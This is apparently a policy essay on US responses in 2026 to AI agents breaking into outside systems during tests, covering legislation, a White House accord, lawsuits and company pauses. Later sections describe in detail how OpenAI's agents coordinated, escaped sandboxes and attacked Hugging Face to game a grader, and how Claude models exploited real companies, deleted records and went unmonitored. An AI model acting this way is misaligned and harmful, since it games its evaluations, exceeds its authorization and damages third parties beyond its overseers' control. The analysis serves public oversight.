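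Criminal law, however, usually requires a person who intended the harm or knew about it. If an AI agent attacks another company against its developer's wishes, a prosecutor may find no such person. Lawsuits can succeed without proof of intent, but like prosecutions they mostly come after the damage is done, which is tolerable when a database is stolen but much less so in a catastrophe.

Paul argued against haste. On the evening of September 16, the day of the letter, Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, asked for unanimous consent to pass his AI Emergency Button Act. The bill would have required every advanced AI model sold in the United States to have an emergency kill switch, with the developer rather than the government deciding when to use it. Kennedy feared that a self-improving model might escape human control, according to Anews' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid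 debate over superintelligence risks* (2026). Paul's objection alone blocked the bill. He said that an open-ended mandate could reach search engines and medical software, and asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into "drug prescription analysis". According to Fox News' *Rand Paul clashes with fellow Republican over AI ‘kill switch’* (2026), he told reporters the next day that regulating an entire industry in one day on the Senate floor would be "crazy".

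Paul offered a bipartisan committee to study the risks of superintelligent AI and possible safeguards. Kennedy refused because another study could mean more delay. He admitted his bill was imperfect but said lawmakers would otherwise never get off their "ice cold, lazy butts", according to The New York Sun's *Rand Paul Spikes Kennedy’s Bill To Mandate AI ‘Kill Switches’*. He told Fox News that he saw "no appetite" among his fellow Republican senators for doing anything.

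Paul was right about procedure. Unanimous consent skips the debate and amendments in which senators might have found the flaws in Kennedy's bill. His medical example is weaker, since Congress could exclude prescription software by covering only models that are very expensive to train. The letter's signers are somewhat open to the same criticism, because they named no threshold. But they asked Congress to empower an agency to set standards. An agency can take evidence first and revise its rules later, so their plan is less likely to freeze the technology than a requirement fixed in a statute.

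Recent history supported Kennedy's position. Fox News notes that Schumer brought lawmakers and technology executives together three years ago to sketch a plan for AI, and that Congress has added no guardrails to AI development since. Still, Kennedy would have given up little by accepting a study committee with a short deadline. He refused, and got neither a law nor a study that night.

Trump's other argument was about competition with China. "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" he wrote on September 14. He claimed that President Xi Jinping had just announced that China would do nothing to stand in AI's way, according to The Western Journal's *Trump Goes Nuclear on Truth Social* (2026). This argument can persuade even someone who takes catastrophic risk seriously. If Congress's rules held American developers back and Chinese ones overtook them, the most capable models might come from companies that Congress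 could not regulate and American auditors could not inspect.

How much this matters depends on how much the rules would slow AI development, and Trump gave no estimate. He also said that the United States was leading "by a lot", which, if true, leaves time for an audit. The leaders of AI companies were less worried about losing the race than he was. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that no amount of competitive pressure "should justify recklessness", according to Associated Press' *Trump dismisses new AI guardrails, says there is a ‘SICK conspiracy’* (2026). Trump found it absurd that industry leaders would ask for regulation that could bankrupt them, but they probably do not expect it to. Business Standard's *Sick conspiracy against AI, data centres* reports that Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, sided with Trump and has described the risks as overblown. Nvidia, however,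 earns its money by selling chips to AI developers.

Trump damaged his own case by calling the danger a hoax, and two weeks later he signed an agreement that treated it as real. Someone can believe that AI might be catastrophic and still prefer prosecution under existing law to new regulation, but if the danger is a hoax, companies have little to police.

### The White House accord

On September 29 Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Elon Musk of xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. "Super intelligence" is the administration's new official name for AI. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* reports that Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, attended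 the meeting but did not sign. Trump told reporters he was seeing "tremendous self-policing" and called the accord "morally binding", according to Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development*.

The text fills one page. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes its four commitments, which the document calls "layers of controls and audits":

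1. **Internal controls.** Each company will monitor its models' capabilities and alignment (whether they behave as intended) during training and deployment, in areas "like cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical threats". It will also ensure that they do not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways".
2. **An internal team.** Staff with the necessary authority will check that the controls, monitoring and detection are working, and that the company fixes any problems.
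3. **An external auditor.** An independent auditor or evaluator will assess whether the same controls are "operating as intended".
4. **A board committee.** An independent committee of the company's directors will oversee the work, receive reports from the internal teams and the auditors, and make sure that problems are fixed.

The companies also agreed to meet to establish standards and best practices. They accepted that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" as the technology develops.

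The first commitment is better than it might have been because it covers training as well as deployment, so it applies before a model reaches customers, as the letter's signers wanted. The ban on unintended hacking is clearly a response to the summer's incidents. The third commitment is weaker than it looks. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the document provides for no government-appointed auditor and no single testing method. The auditor checks whether a company's controls work as intended, but the company decides what they are intended to do. A developer with weak controls could therefore pass even a competent audit, as long as the controls worked as designed.

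The accord is not legally enforceable, and it contains no penalty for breaking it or procedure for complaints. A company that broke it might still lose customers' trust or anger a president who has other ways to hurt it. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive business claims, might also treat a broken public promise as deception, although it would be hard to prove that a company's controls were not "robust". Somebody would first have to discover the breach, and the auditor reports to the company's own directors.

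The letter's signers had identified this weakness thirteen days earlier, when they argued that voluntary transparency goes only as far as companies allow. Under the accord, the companies do not promise to publish the auditor's findings or the directors' response, so the public might learn that an audit took place without learning whether the company passed. The accord therefore adopts the idea behind the signers' second demand without making audits mandatory or requiring companies to publish the results.

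Shri Narayanan, an engineering professor at the University of Southern California, told the Associated Press that the accord balances regulation with the freedom needed to innovate, including in safety. His argument has some merit, because six rivals making the same promise at once may each find it easier to spend money on safety without fearing that the others will not. But the Associated Press notes that the companies were already taking some of these steps or had previously committed to them. President Biden brokered voluntary safety commitments with a similar group of companies in 2023, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). The fact that a president sought new promises three years later suggests that the earlier ones were not enough.

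Crowell & Moring, a law firm, also warns that meetings where competitors agree on standards may raise antitrust concerns. Customers had already sued several developers for allegedly coordinating to slow AI development. Congress could remove that risk by setting the standards itself or by exempting safety cooperation from antitrust law. Even companies that want to restrain themselves might therefore benefit from legislation.

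### The Super Intelligence Force

On October 4 Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy. Its leader, Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton, said it would assess AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days (by about the start of February 2027). According to Lau and colleagues, the vice chairs are FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson, Pentagon technology chief Emil Michael, and Scott Kupor, who heads the federal personnel office.

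The assessment might serve some of the purposes of the committee that Paul proposed. But Paul's committee would have been bipartisan, while the Force reports to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles, according to Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*. The Force's stated purpose is to ensure that America "continues to lead the World" in the technology. Officials with that assignment may be reluctant to recommend anything that slows the companies down.

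The Force has at least set some deadlines for the accord. At a meeting on December 3, the six companies agreed to form their internal teams and hire external auditors by December 31, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. They committed to minimum standards for their internal controls by January 31, 2027, and "will aim" to have their board committees review compliance by the same day. These deadlines make it easier to notice if a company does nothing, but they carry no announced penalty and came more than two months after a signing ceremony meant to reassure the public.

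### The June export controls

Trump's claim about existing powers is easier to judge by how the government has used them. On September 14 he boasted that his administration had already stopped Anthropic from doing "bad, or potentially bad" things. The administration had indeed forced the company to withdraw two models in June.

An executive order of June 2 asked developers to voluntarily submit their most advanced models for government review up to 30 days before release. It also ordered a classified process for measuring models' hacking abilities. The law firm King & Spalding observed that at least part of the evaluation would therefore take place out of public view. The order pleased Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Senator Mark Warner also welcomed it, but said the administration had "belatedly discovered" the need to redo something it had dismantled in its first year, Newsday reported.

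Ten days later the government used compulsion. *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026) describes the events. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, reportedly told Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent about a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards, in Anthropic's Fable 5. Officials asked Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 and the related Mythos 5. Amodei refused, arguing that a "narrow potential jailbreak" did not justify pulling the models from everyone. The administration then imposed export controls, which restrict what companies may send abroad or share with foreign nationals. Anthropic could not block foreign users and foreign employees in real time, so it shut off public access worldwide.

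White House officials at first said that Anthropic could release the models again only if it guaranteed that nobody could bypass the safeguards on any of its frontier models. Security experts thought such a guarantee might be impossible. After two weeks of negotiation, the Commerce Department let about 100 vetted American companies, federal agencies and national laboratories use Mythos 5, and on June 30 it lifted the controls entirely. By then Anthropic had blocked the jailbreak and begun work with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on shared standards for rating the severity of jailbreaks. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick warned that the department "reserves the right to reevaluate" if the company failed to meet its commitments.

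The episode supports Trump on one point, since it shows that the government can take a model off the market quickly without a new law, and the company fixed the flaw. But export controls apply to sharing a model, and the June order's review takes place shortly before release. Neither gave officials a routine way to inspect a developer's internal tests, such as the one OpenAI's agents escaped from in July.

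The government's conduct was also hard to predict. Anthropic could not have known which flaw would trigger a ban or what would end it. Four House members from both parties demanded to know the ban's legal basis, and a legal technology company sued because its developers in Canada had lost access. Dean Ball, the primary author of Trump's AI Action Plan, who was about to join OpenAI, said the government's requirements "change constantly and are always a secret, even to the administration itself". At the end of June, OpenAI limited the release of its GPT-5.6 models at the White House's request, though it may not have felt entirely free to refuse after what had happened to Anthropic.

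The administration did not become much more open afterwards. In early August it met the leading companies to end the confusion over the rules for frontier models, but kept its rulebook private, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*. In September, Americans for Responsible Innovation and its allies were still asking for the framework to be published.

This is hard to reconcile with the argument that regulation would hand victory to China. For more than two weeks, the administration kept two of the country's most advanced models from nearly all their users because of a flaw that Anthropic considered narrow. With a published standard, Anthropic might have fixed the flaw before release, or both sides might have known that it was too small to matter. The letter's signers could reasonably answer Trump that AI companies already face mandates, but learn what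 they are only when an official contacts them.

### The FTC inquiry

In October the FTC subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic in an investigation of possible violations of consumer protection law. It demanded documents on recent security incidents and the companies' safeguards, along with marketing materials and privacy policies. Later that month it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives.

Here existing law overcomes part of the letter's objection. A company that receives a subpoena cannot simply decide how much to reveal, as it can under the accord. The FTC has a fair chance of finding any incidents the companies have hidden, and it did not need to wait for Congress to act. But the subpoenas came about three months after the July attack, and the FTC can act only on violations of consumer protection law. A developer that described a dangerous model honestly and did not harm its customers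 might not have broken that law. Subpoenas also do not inform the public, because the companies give their documents to the agency.

The inquiry also raises a question of fairness. Anthropic had told prospective investors to expect "disproportionate government scrutiny", and Axios thought the FTC's focus on the company appeared to confirm this. The FTC may have good reasons, as Anthropic has disclosed several incidents. But Anthropic has also quarreled with the administration, and the FTC is no longer independent of the president, since the Supreme Court ruled in *Trump v. Slaughter* in June that presidents may fire its commissioners at will. FTC chairman Ferguson now also helps lead a task force meant to keep American AI ahead.

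The ruling is also a problem for the letter's signers, because an agency that wrote their binding standards would probably answer to the president too. Congress could at least require that agency to publish its rules. A company would then have grounds to challenge unequal treatment in court, and everyone else could check whether the agency was enforcing the rules.

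## The case that the letter asks too little: slowing or stopping development

Trump and Paul thought Congress should impose less than the signers wanted. Two of the organizations that signed, Public Citizen and the Alliance for Secure AI, have since gone much further than the letter and asked a court to freeze the development of more capable models.

The case for a freeze starts from the premise that a safety standard works only if developers know how to meet it. A regulator can require a car to stop within a certain distance because engineers know how to build brakes. The two groups and their fellow plaintiffs say there is "no reliable method to control" the defendants' AI systems, according to CBS News' *Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI developers can't control their own tech*. If they are right, a regulator can set either a standard that no new model meets, which amounts to a ban, or one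 that unsafe models pass. Independent evaluators would not solve the problem, because they can find a fault without knowing how to fix it.

An agency with the powers the signers want could meet this objection by forbidding training beyond some level until a developer had shown that it could control its systems. But Congress would first have to pass the law and the agency would have to write the rules, and companies would keep developing AI in the meantime. Supporters of a halt want development to stop first and resume once the rules exist.

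Some signers had held this view for years. In 2023, the Future of Life Institute published the best-known early call for a pause. In it, more than 1,000 industry leaders and scientists asked AI laboratories to "immediately pause for at least 6 months" and governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories refused, according to *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, from Sanders's Senate office. The laboratories did not pause. Malo Bourgon's Machine Intelligence Research Institute favors an international halt to the development of superintelligence, which usually means AI that outperforms people at most intellectual tasks.

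### The Sanders and Casar bill

Senator Bernie Sanders, a Vermont independent, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, announced on September 3 that they would seek a permanent ban on superintelligence and a temporary pause on advanced AI. Sanders introduced the Senate bill, S. 5493, on September 23, and Casar introduced H.R. 10538 the next day (The Standard, *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*). The Senate bill has not moved since it went to the Commerce Committee, but Sanders plans to bring it back in January (Gioino, 2026, *Bernie Sanders declared AI a national emergency*).

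The sponsors, Sanders and Casar, changed their definition of superintelligence between the announcement and the bill. At first, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* covered any AI that could "match or exceed" human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks". That might have outlawed a product already on sale, because on the day of the announcement OpenAI released Astra, a model that the company's president, Greg Brockman, said could be powerful enough to count as artificial general intelligence, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). By September 23, the definition required a system to exceed human performance "across most domains" or be capable of destroying or disempowering humanity, according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*.

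The second wording is better, but a developer would still struggle to apply it. Somebody has to list the domains and decide whether to compare the model with an average person or an expert. Testing whether a system could disempower humanity is even harder, and a developer might find out only after building it.

The bill therefore also bans AI with "superintelligence precursor characteristics". These include the capacity to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, or to modify its own functions, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). Acting on early signs makes sense if the finished system would be too dangerous to test. But almost any chatbot can write a convincing lie on request, so regulators would have to decide what level of deceptive ability triggers the ban. Even a ban would need detailed standards like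 those the letter's signers want an agency to write.

The pause would generally apply to models trained with at least 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the threshold that Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed in August. Nobody could train, modify or fine-tune these models, or deploy unreleased ones, until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had issued its safety rules. The Standard mentions no end date for the pause, so a slow confirmation or a lawsuit over the rules could prolong it for years. Read literally, the ban on modification would also stop a developer from retraining a released model to fix a security flaw.

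After the pause, companies would have to submit plans before developing an advanced model and get approval before releasing it. The department could order a dangerous system disconnected from the internet, altered or disabled, according to *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* (Tom's Guide). People who recklessly broke certain provisions could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies could lose their authorization to operate. This permanent system would meet much of the letter's first two demands.

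One of the sponsors' better arguments is that the companies once promised something similar. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Sanders's Senate office, quotes OpenAI's commitment to "halt further development" if a model became too dangerous to operate safely without safeguards, along with comparable commitments from Meta and Anthropic. Swante Scholz, a Google DeepMind engineer speaking personally, endorsed the bill and called an existential catastrophe the "most likely outcome" of the current path, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). Brendan Steinhauser, chief executive of the Alliance for Secure AI, praised the sponsors but wanted "a more measured approach".

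Public opinion gives Sanders some support. A majority in the AP-NORC poll thought AI was developing too fast, and about two in three Americans saw at least a "moderate" risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity, according to a Politico poll cited in *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban* (Giella, 2026). But neither result measures support for a ban or a pause. Someone who thinks AI is moving too fast might be content with mandatory audits, and might change their mind about a pause after hearing its downsides.

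### The lawsuits

Seven weeks after declining to endorse the ban, the Alliance for Secure AI joined Public Citizen, the Heat Initiative and the Irreplaceable Education Fund in suing Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division. The plaintiffs filed in San Francisco on November 12. According to *AI Labs Say Their Tech Could Kill Everyone* (Athrappully, 2026), they want an immediate order barring each company from developing or deploying any system more capable than its best current model. The companies could keep selling their existing models under the order.

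The plaintiffs rely on section 17200 of California's Business and Professions Code, which prohibits unfair competition. The law covers far more than disputes between rival businesses, and a plaintiff can base a claim on a company's breach of another law. The nonprofits argue that the five developers have violated California's policy of developing frontier AI safely, created a public nuisance (a harm to the health or property of the community) and undermined the protection of computers against unauthorized access. They also cite a California law that bars a developer from arguing in its defense that its AI caused the harm autonomously. This law could matter a great deal in any case about July's attack, which no human at OpenAI ordered.

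The plaintiffs still face serious obstacles. A judge might respond to the break-ins that have already happened by ordering safer testing, but the case for freezing every more capable model depends mainly on harm that has yet to occur. The nonprofits must also show that the companies injured them. They say they had to divert resources from other planned work, according to Boston 25 News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*. To enforce a freeze, the judge would need a way to measure capability, since a new model may be better than its predecessor at programming and worse at something else.

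An order would also bind only the five defendants. Amazon is not one of them, and *Call Me A Radical* (Phillips, 2026) reports that on December 1 it unveiled Ergo, a large model that anyone can download and modify. A long freeze would give Amazon and foreign developers time to catch up, and they might be no more careful than the defendants.

Public Citizen's lawsuit is compatible with the letter it signed if the freeze that the lawsuit seeks is temporary. In a message that Sommer (2026) reposted, Public Citizen says the companies must pause "until enforceable safety standards are in place". By that account, the freeze is a stopgap that would end once the law the letter's signers want is in force. The threat of a freeze might also persuade the companies to support such a law.

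The complaint, however, supports a longer freeze than that. If no reliable method of control exists, Congress cannot create one by passing a law. Phil Aroneanu, who runs the Irreplaceable Education Fund, wants the freeze to last until "the technology is under control" and the public has a say in its future, according to Orlando Advocate's *Coalition of Nonprofits Files Landmark Lawsuit*. His group did not sign the letter. Public Citizen's two demands are consistent only if the new standards would prevent uncontrollable models from being built. The letter's signers never asked for standards that strict.

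Florida is seeking something closer to what the letter asks for. Its attorney general, James Uthmeier, sued OpenAI and Altman in June, accusing the company of misrepresenting ChatGPT's safety. According to EPIC, a privacy group, the state asked the court to find that OpenAI's marketing and sale of ChatGPT in Florida was a public nuisance and that the company had breached its duty of care to consumers. In September the state also asked the judge to bar OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight. The judge had not ruled by mid-November, according to Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division*.

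If Florida won its lawsuit, a state judge would impose something like the letter's second demand on a single company. OpenAI replied that AI policies should apply to "the entire AI industry – not just one company". That is a fair objection, and it is a reason to prefer legislation to lawsuits.

In October eight more states sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had coached users, including teenagers, to harm themselves or others. They want financial penalties and an order barring the company from developing self-improving models unless it can ensure the models are aligned with human values. The alleged harm is grave but has little to do with self-improvement, and a court may hesitate to restrict research because of what a chatbot told its users.

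### The companies' own slowdown

Amodei published his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* on September 12, days after Coxon resigned from Anthropic. He had already warned in June that serious risks from biology, and then from AI autonomy, might soon follow the hacking risks that Claude Mythos Preview had revealed. In the essay, he called on the industry to "slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models" and promised outside evaluators embedded access to Anthropic's systems. Lau and colleagues report that Altman agreed the same day and said he would match the commitment. Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed the essay but announced no similar commitments.

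OpenAI's training pause on September 25 was the most concrete result. It followed disclosures that the company's agents had broken into or probed American and Australian government websites. OpenAI said it would not resume training its most capable models until it had additional safeguards, but no outsider had the power to decide whether those safeguards were good enough.

On November 30 Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay pretraining, the first main stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks. It would also wait 14 days before using a new frontier model in research to improve its successors. Fourteen days is not long for evaluators to examine a model, though any delay sets a company back in a race. Altman and Brockman wrote the same day that developers should have to show they have sufficient safeguards before passing each new capability threshold. They wanted shared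 standards so that more cautious companies would not suffer "a competitive disadvantage".

That disadvantage is the main reason a voluntary slowdown may not last. Hassabis said in January that he would support a pause if he knew other companies and countries were pausing too. The kind of pacing agreement that Bores and other state legislators had requested could give each company that assurance.

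Such an agreement, however, raises the same antitrust problem as the accord's meetings on standards. A company is free to slow down on its own, but if rivals agree to hold back better products, their customers lose the benefit of competition, much as they would if the rivals fixed prices. Within a week of the essay, four paying subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Gemini filed a proposed class action against Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's company. The subscribers could cite statements like Altman's public promise to match Amodei's commitment, although a promise to admit evaluators is much easier to defend than a promise to delay a product.

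Good intentions may not protect the companies from antitrust liability. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's argument that it could ban competitive bidding because low bids would lead to unsafe buildings. Companies that want a firm pacing agreement therefore have reason to ask Congress for an exemption.

Hawley opposes an antitrust exemption for AI companies. "No to them colluding any further," he said at the September 30 hearing, MeriTalk reports. He objected to executives who call their products uncontrollable while avoiding responsibility for the damage, and he would rather make them liable for it. His suspicion is reasonable, since companies could use a broad exemption to delay cheaper products or shut out newcomers. Congress could reduce that danger by protecting only published agreements that a regulator had approved and that did not affect prices. It could also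 set the pace of development itself, as Amodei seemed to accept when he called on November 30 for a legal speed limit on AI that builds itself.

### Foreign competitors and lost benefits

Neither an exemption nor an American speed limit would bind China. Casar acknowledged that some people, including some in the technology industry, oppose a mandatory domestic pause without an international agreement. His bill would direct the new department to seek agreements with other countries, but the pause would not depend on them. At the September 30 hearing, Senator Joni Ernst, an Iowa Republican, said the United States must keep innovating and not "fall behind China". Concern about falling behind China is a stronger objection to a pause than to the letter's audits, which might slow American companies only a little.

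Supporters of a ban can answer that a country gains nothing by being first to build a machine it cannot control. That gives the United States and China a shared reason to stop, but only if both governments believe it. Trump told the United Nations in September that he would encourage superintelligence, "not rein it in".

Even willing governments would need a way to catch cheating. Representative Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, wants an agreement with China on "basic inspections and safety standards". Inspectors could probably find the large data centers that frontier training requires. But companies use the same chips to serve customers, so inspectors would also have to know what the chips were computing. Developers also keep finding ways to get more from the same amount of computing power, so any fixed limit would gradually become too loose.

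The benefits lost to a pause are harder to estimate. Daniel Castro, president of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a technology policy think tank, called banning advances in AI "a profound mistake". In a statement from ITIF (2026), he argued that more capable systems could speed up medical and scientific discoveries, raise productivity and lower families' costs. Casar also hopes for medical breakthroughs and says his bill would not pause all AI systems. Companies could still find new uses for existing models during a pause, but patients would die waiting for any cure that depended on a better model.

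The pause would immediately hold back models that may be useful and reasonably safe. The permanent ban on superintelligence would have little effect until a company came close to building such a system, but the loss could then be far greater, because Congress would have given up whatever only superintelligence could provide. A limit that a developer could pass by proving that its safeguards work, as Altman and Brockman suggest, would avoid that permanent loss. It would also fit within the letter's first demand if Congress let the agency refuse permission until the developer provided that proof.

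## What the summer's incidents and the insiders' warnings show

By September 16, the developers had published long reports on most of the incidents that the signers did not name. One signer, Public Citizen (2026), had been more specific in a July 29 letter to Congress, which cited press coverage of an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. OpenAI's agents carried out the attack, which was the largest of the summer's incidents and the first to become public.

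### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In July OpenAI was measuring how well its models could attack software. In its test, ExploitGym, an agent is given a program with a known weakness and has to break in and retrieve a hidden piece of text, called a flag. To measure the models' full ability, OpenAI left off the safeguards that restrain its commercial products. It ran the agents in sandboxes, computers sealed off from the internet and, in this test, from one another. But the agents could all install software packages through a shared server.

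Some of the tasks were probably impossible. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that none of the company's models had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and that these made up 93 percent of the tasks the agents discussed with one another. The agents kept trying, and found ways to leave messages on the shared server and to reach the internet through a flaw in the server.

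The research groups METR and Redwood Research sent three investigators to OpenAI's offices for a total of six days. Their *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files by July 13, and that about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. The agents assigned one another work, shared stolen credentials and sometimes risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the group.

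They were trying to cheat, and they misunderstood the test. Within hours they had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task. But after reading a paper about ExploitGym, they believed the automated grader would also check how they had obtained the flag. They broke into Hugging Face mainly to learn how the grader worked so they could fool it. OpenAI's grader didn't check how flags were obtained, so the attack didn't improve their scores.

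The agents ran their own commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, downloaded four private code repositories and took credentials and a limited amount of internal data, according to OpenAI's technical report. They went from a foothold on one server to administrator-level access across several groups of machines in less than 13 hours. In updates to its first disclosure, OpenAI (2026) added that the agents had used leaked credentials to enter four accounts on four other services. OpenAI found no effect on its own customers' data. The known harm was the theft of data and credentials and the work of rebuilding the systems.

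Hugging Face noticed the break-in before OpenAI did. It disclosed the incident on July 16 without knowing whose agents were responsible, and it had contacted the FBI before OpenAI realized its own models were involved, The Decoder reports. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on July 17, but only as a customer worried about its data. On July 19, an alert about unusual activity on its own network led OpenAI to the agents, which had by then gained administrator access to one of its research clusters. OpenAI connected the two investigations on July 20 and told the public the next day.

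OpenAI had missed several earlier chances. In late May an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board and agents reaching the internet without permission. On June 27 a security alert led responders to agents doing much the same in an earlier ExploitGym run. The staff on call advised that there was no need to stop it. A week later, the agents' activity crashed the shared server. OpenAI repaired it and resumed testing on July 7, and the agents were back on the internet the next day.

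OpenAI puts some of the blame on training. It found that cheating and unauthorized communication had both increased during a training run that contributed to the main model involved, and that training had reinforced some of the cheating. It also admits that it had not extended its monitoring of models' written reasoning to these tests. It says its current monitoring system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

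### Anthropic's four cases

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on July 30, describes a review of 141,006 test runs that turned up three break-ins. The company found a fourth in August and disclosed it on September 9, a week before the letter, in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*.

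Each time, Claude was taking a test, built by an outside firm called Irregular, in which it had to retrieve a flag from a fictional company's computers. Anthropic told Claude that it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left it connected. None of the instructions listed which systems were off limits.

| Claude model | What it did | How it treated signs that its target was real |
|---|---|---|
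| Early version of Opus 4.6 (January) | Broke into outside systems after failing to abort its task | Anthropic had not yet studied this in depth |
| Opus 4.7 | In four runs, attacked a real company with the same name as the fictional target; took data and deleted records | Recognized that the company was real but assumed it was part of the exercise |
| Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package that ran on 15 outside systems, then used a security company's leaked credentials to enter its database | Repeatedly concluded that the internet was simulated |
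| Internal research model | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application | Eventually concluded that the target was real and stopped |

Nobody at Anthropic or Irregular noticed any of this as it happened, although the runs lasted between 10 and 34 hours. Anthropic took about seven months to find the January case. The public repository that hosted the malicious package removed it automatically after about an hour, but the two victims Anthropic managed to reach in July had detected nothing and learned of the break-ins only because Anthropic had looked for them.

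### Meta, Google and a British test

Meta's case became public on August 5. According to Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026), the company said that another misconfiguration by Irregular had given one of its models internet access, and that the model had exploited a weakness in an outside service. Reuters also cites a report in The Information that the model was Muse Spark 1.1 and that it had altered the victim's internal systems. Irregular replied that this was the same fault Anthropic had already disclosed, and that it involved no "sandbox escape or a sophisticated cyber action". NPR (2026) reported that Meta would not give further details of what its model did. Meta's statement left out what the company had told the model, who discovered the break-in and how long the discovery took.

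Google confirmed a similar case, in which its Gemini model hacked three companies, The Indian Express reported in September. The signers may not have known about it. MeriTalk's *Bipartisan House Lawmakers Call for Swift Action on AI Safeguards* reports that ten House members from both parties wrote to their leaders about the summer's incidents on September 15. They named OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, but apparently not Google.

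Another case received less attention than it deserved. On August 4 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorized actions on the live internet during a test. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) notes that the testers had given the model internet access deliberately, not through a misconfiguration. Anthropic left the case out of its September assessment and promised a separate one.

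### How accurately the letter describes the incidents

"Multi-agent" describes the attack on Hugging Face and the events at OpenAI that led up to it, but not Anthropic's four cases. Each of those runs involved a single copy of Claude, and Anthropic found no attempt to coordinate with others. Meta also described the actions of one model. The signers may have had other reports in mind, since Senator Richard Blumenthal had just asked OpenAI about claims that its agents were using public websites to coordinate more widely, according to a Reuters report carried by CNA. The developers had confirmed a wave of incidents, but only one was multi-agent, so a rule aimed at groups of agents would have missed most of them.

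The signers also wrote of models "escaping human oversight". It would have been more accurate, and just as alarming, to write that the companies were not watching. OpenAI's agents did break through controls built to contain them, and they were on the internet for eleven days before an alert exposed them. But the oversight they escaped was partly switched off, and staff who had caught similar behavior in June let it continue. Anthropic's models did not need to escape, because their internet connection was already open. Still, for months they acted outside what Anthropic had authorized without the company noticing, which is loss of control in the ordinary sense.

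The signers' phrase "committing cybersecurity crimes" is loose, because the main federal hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, punishes people who intentionally access a computer without authorization, and a model cannot be a defendant. But the signers were describing how serious the conduct was, and they were right about that. If a human employee had knowingly done what OpenAI's agents did, a prosecutor would have had an easy case. One agent noted in its reasoning that using a leaked credential against Hugging Face was "arguably unauthorized", but carried on.

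The letter gives no examples to support its charge that companies have "not been fully transparent about loss-of-control incidents with unreleased models," but OpenAI's handling of this summer's incident lends the charge some support. OpenAI's first statement, on July 21, described models breaking out of a test and its own security team discovering them. It did not mention the message board, the hundreds of cooperating agents or the warnings in May and June. OpenAI called those findings preliminary, and its leaders may not yet have known the full story, but the June 27 responders already knew that agents were using a message board. The company published a detailed account five weeks later, but Forlini (2026) wrote in Fortune that it had still left some things undisclosed.

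OpenAI set the scope of the outside investigators' work, which excluded the company's response to the incident, the effectiveness of its safeguards and most of what happened before July 7. The investigators could therefore describe the agents' behavior in detail but could not judge why staff had let the earlier run continue. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from their report, although the investigators say the report notes any removal that was important to their conclusions.

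Anthropic was more open, since it searched for break-ins that no victim had reported, but its first account was also incomplete. In July it wrote that Opus 4.7 had extracted credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of a company's data. Only the September assessment mentions that the model deleted records. Anthropic may have learned of the deletion later, as it did with the fourth case. Meta's short statement is the clearest example of a company choosing to say little.

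Like the House members who objected to "self-selected public reporting of incidents of concern", the signers complained that the companies decide what outsiders learn. The signers did not allege deliberate concealment, and the incidents and warnings do not prove it.

### Faulty tests or reckless models

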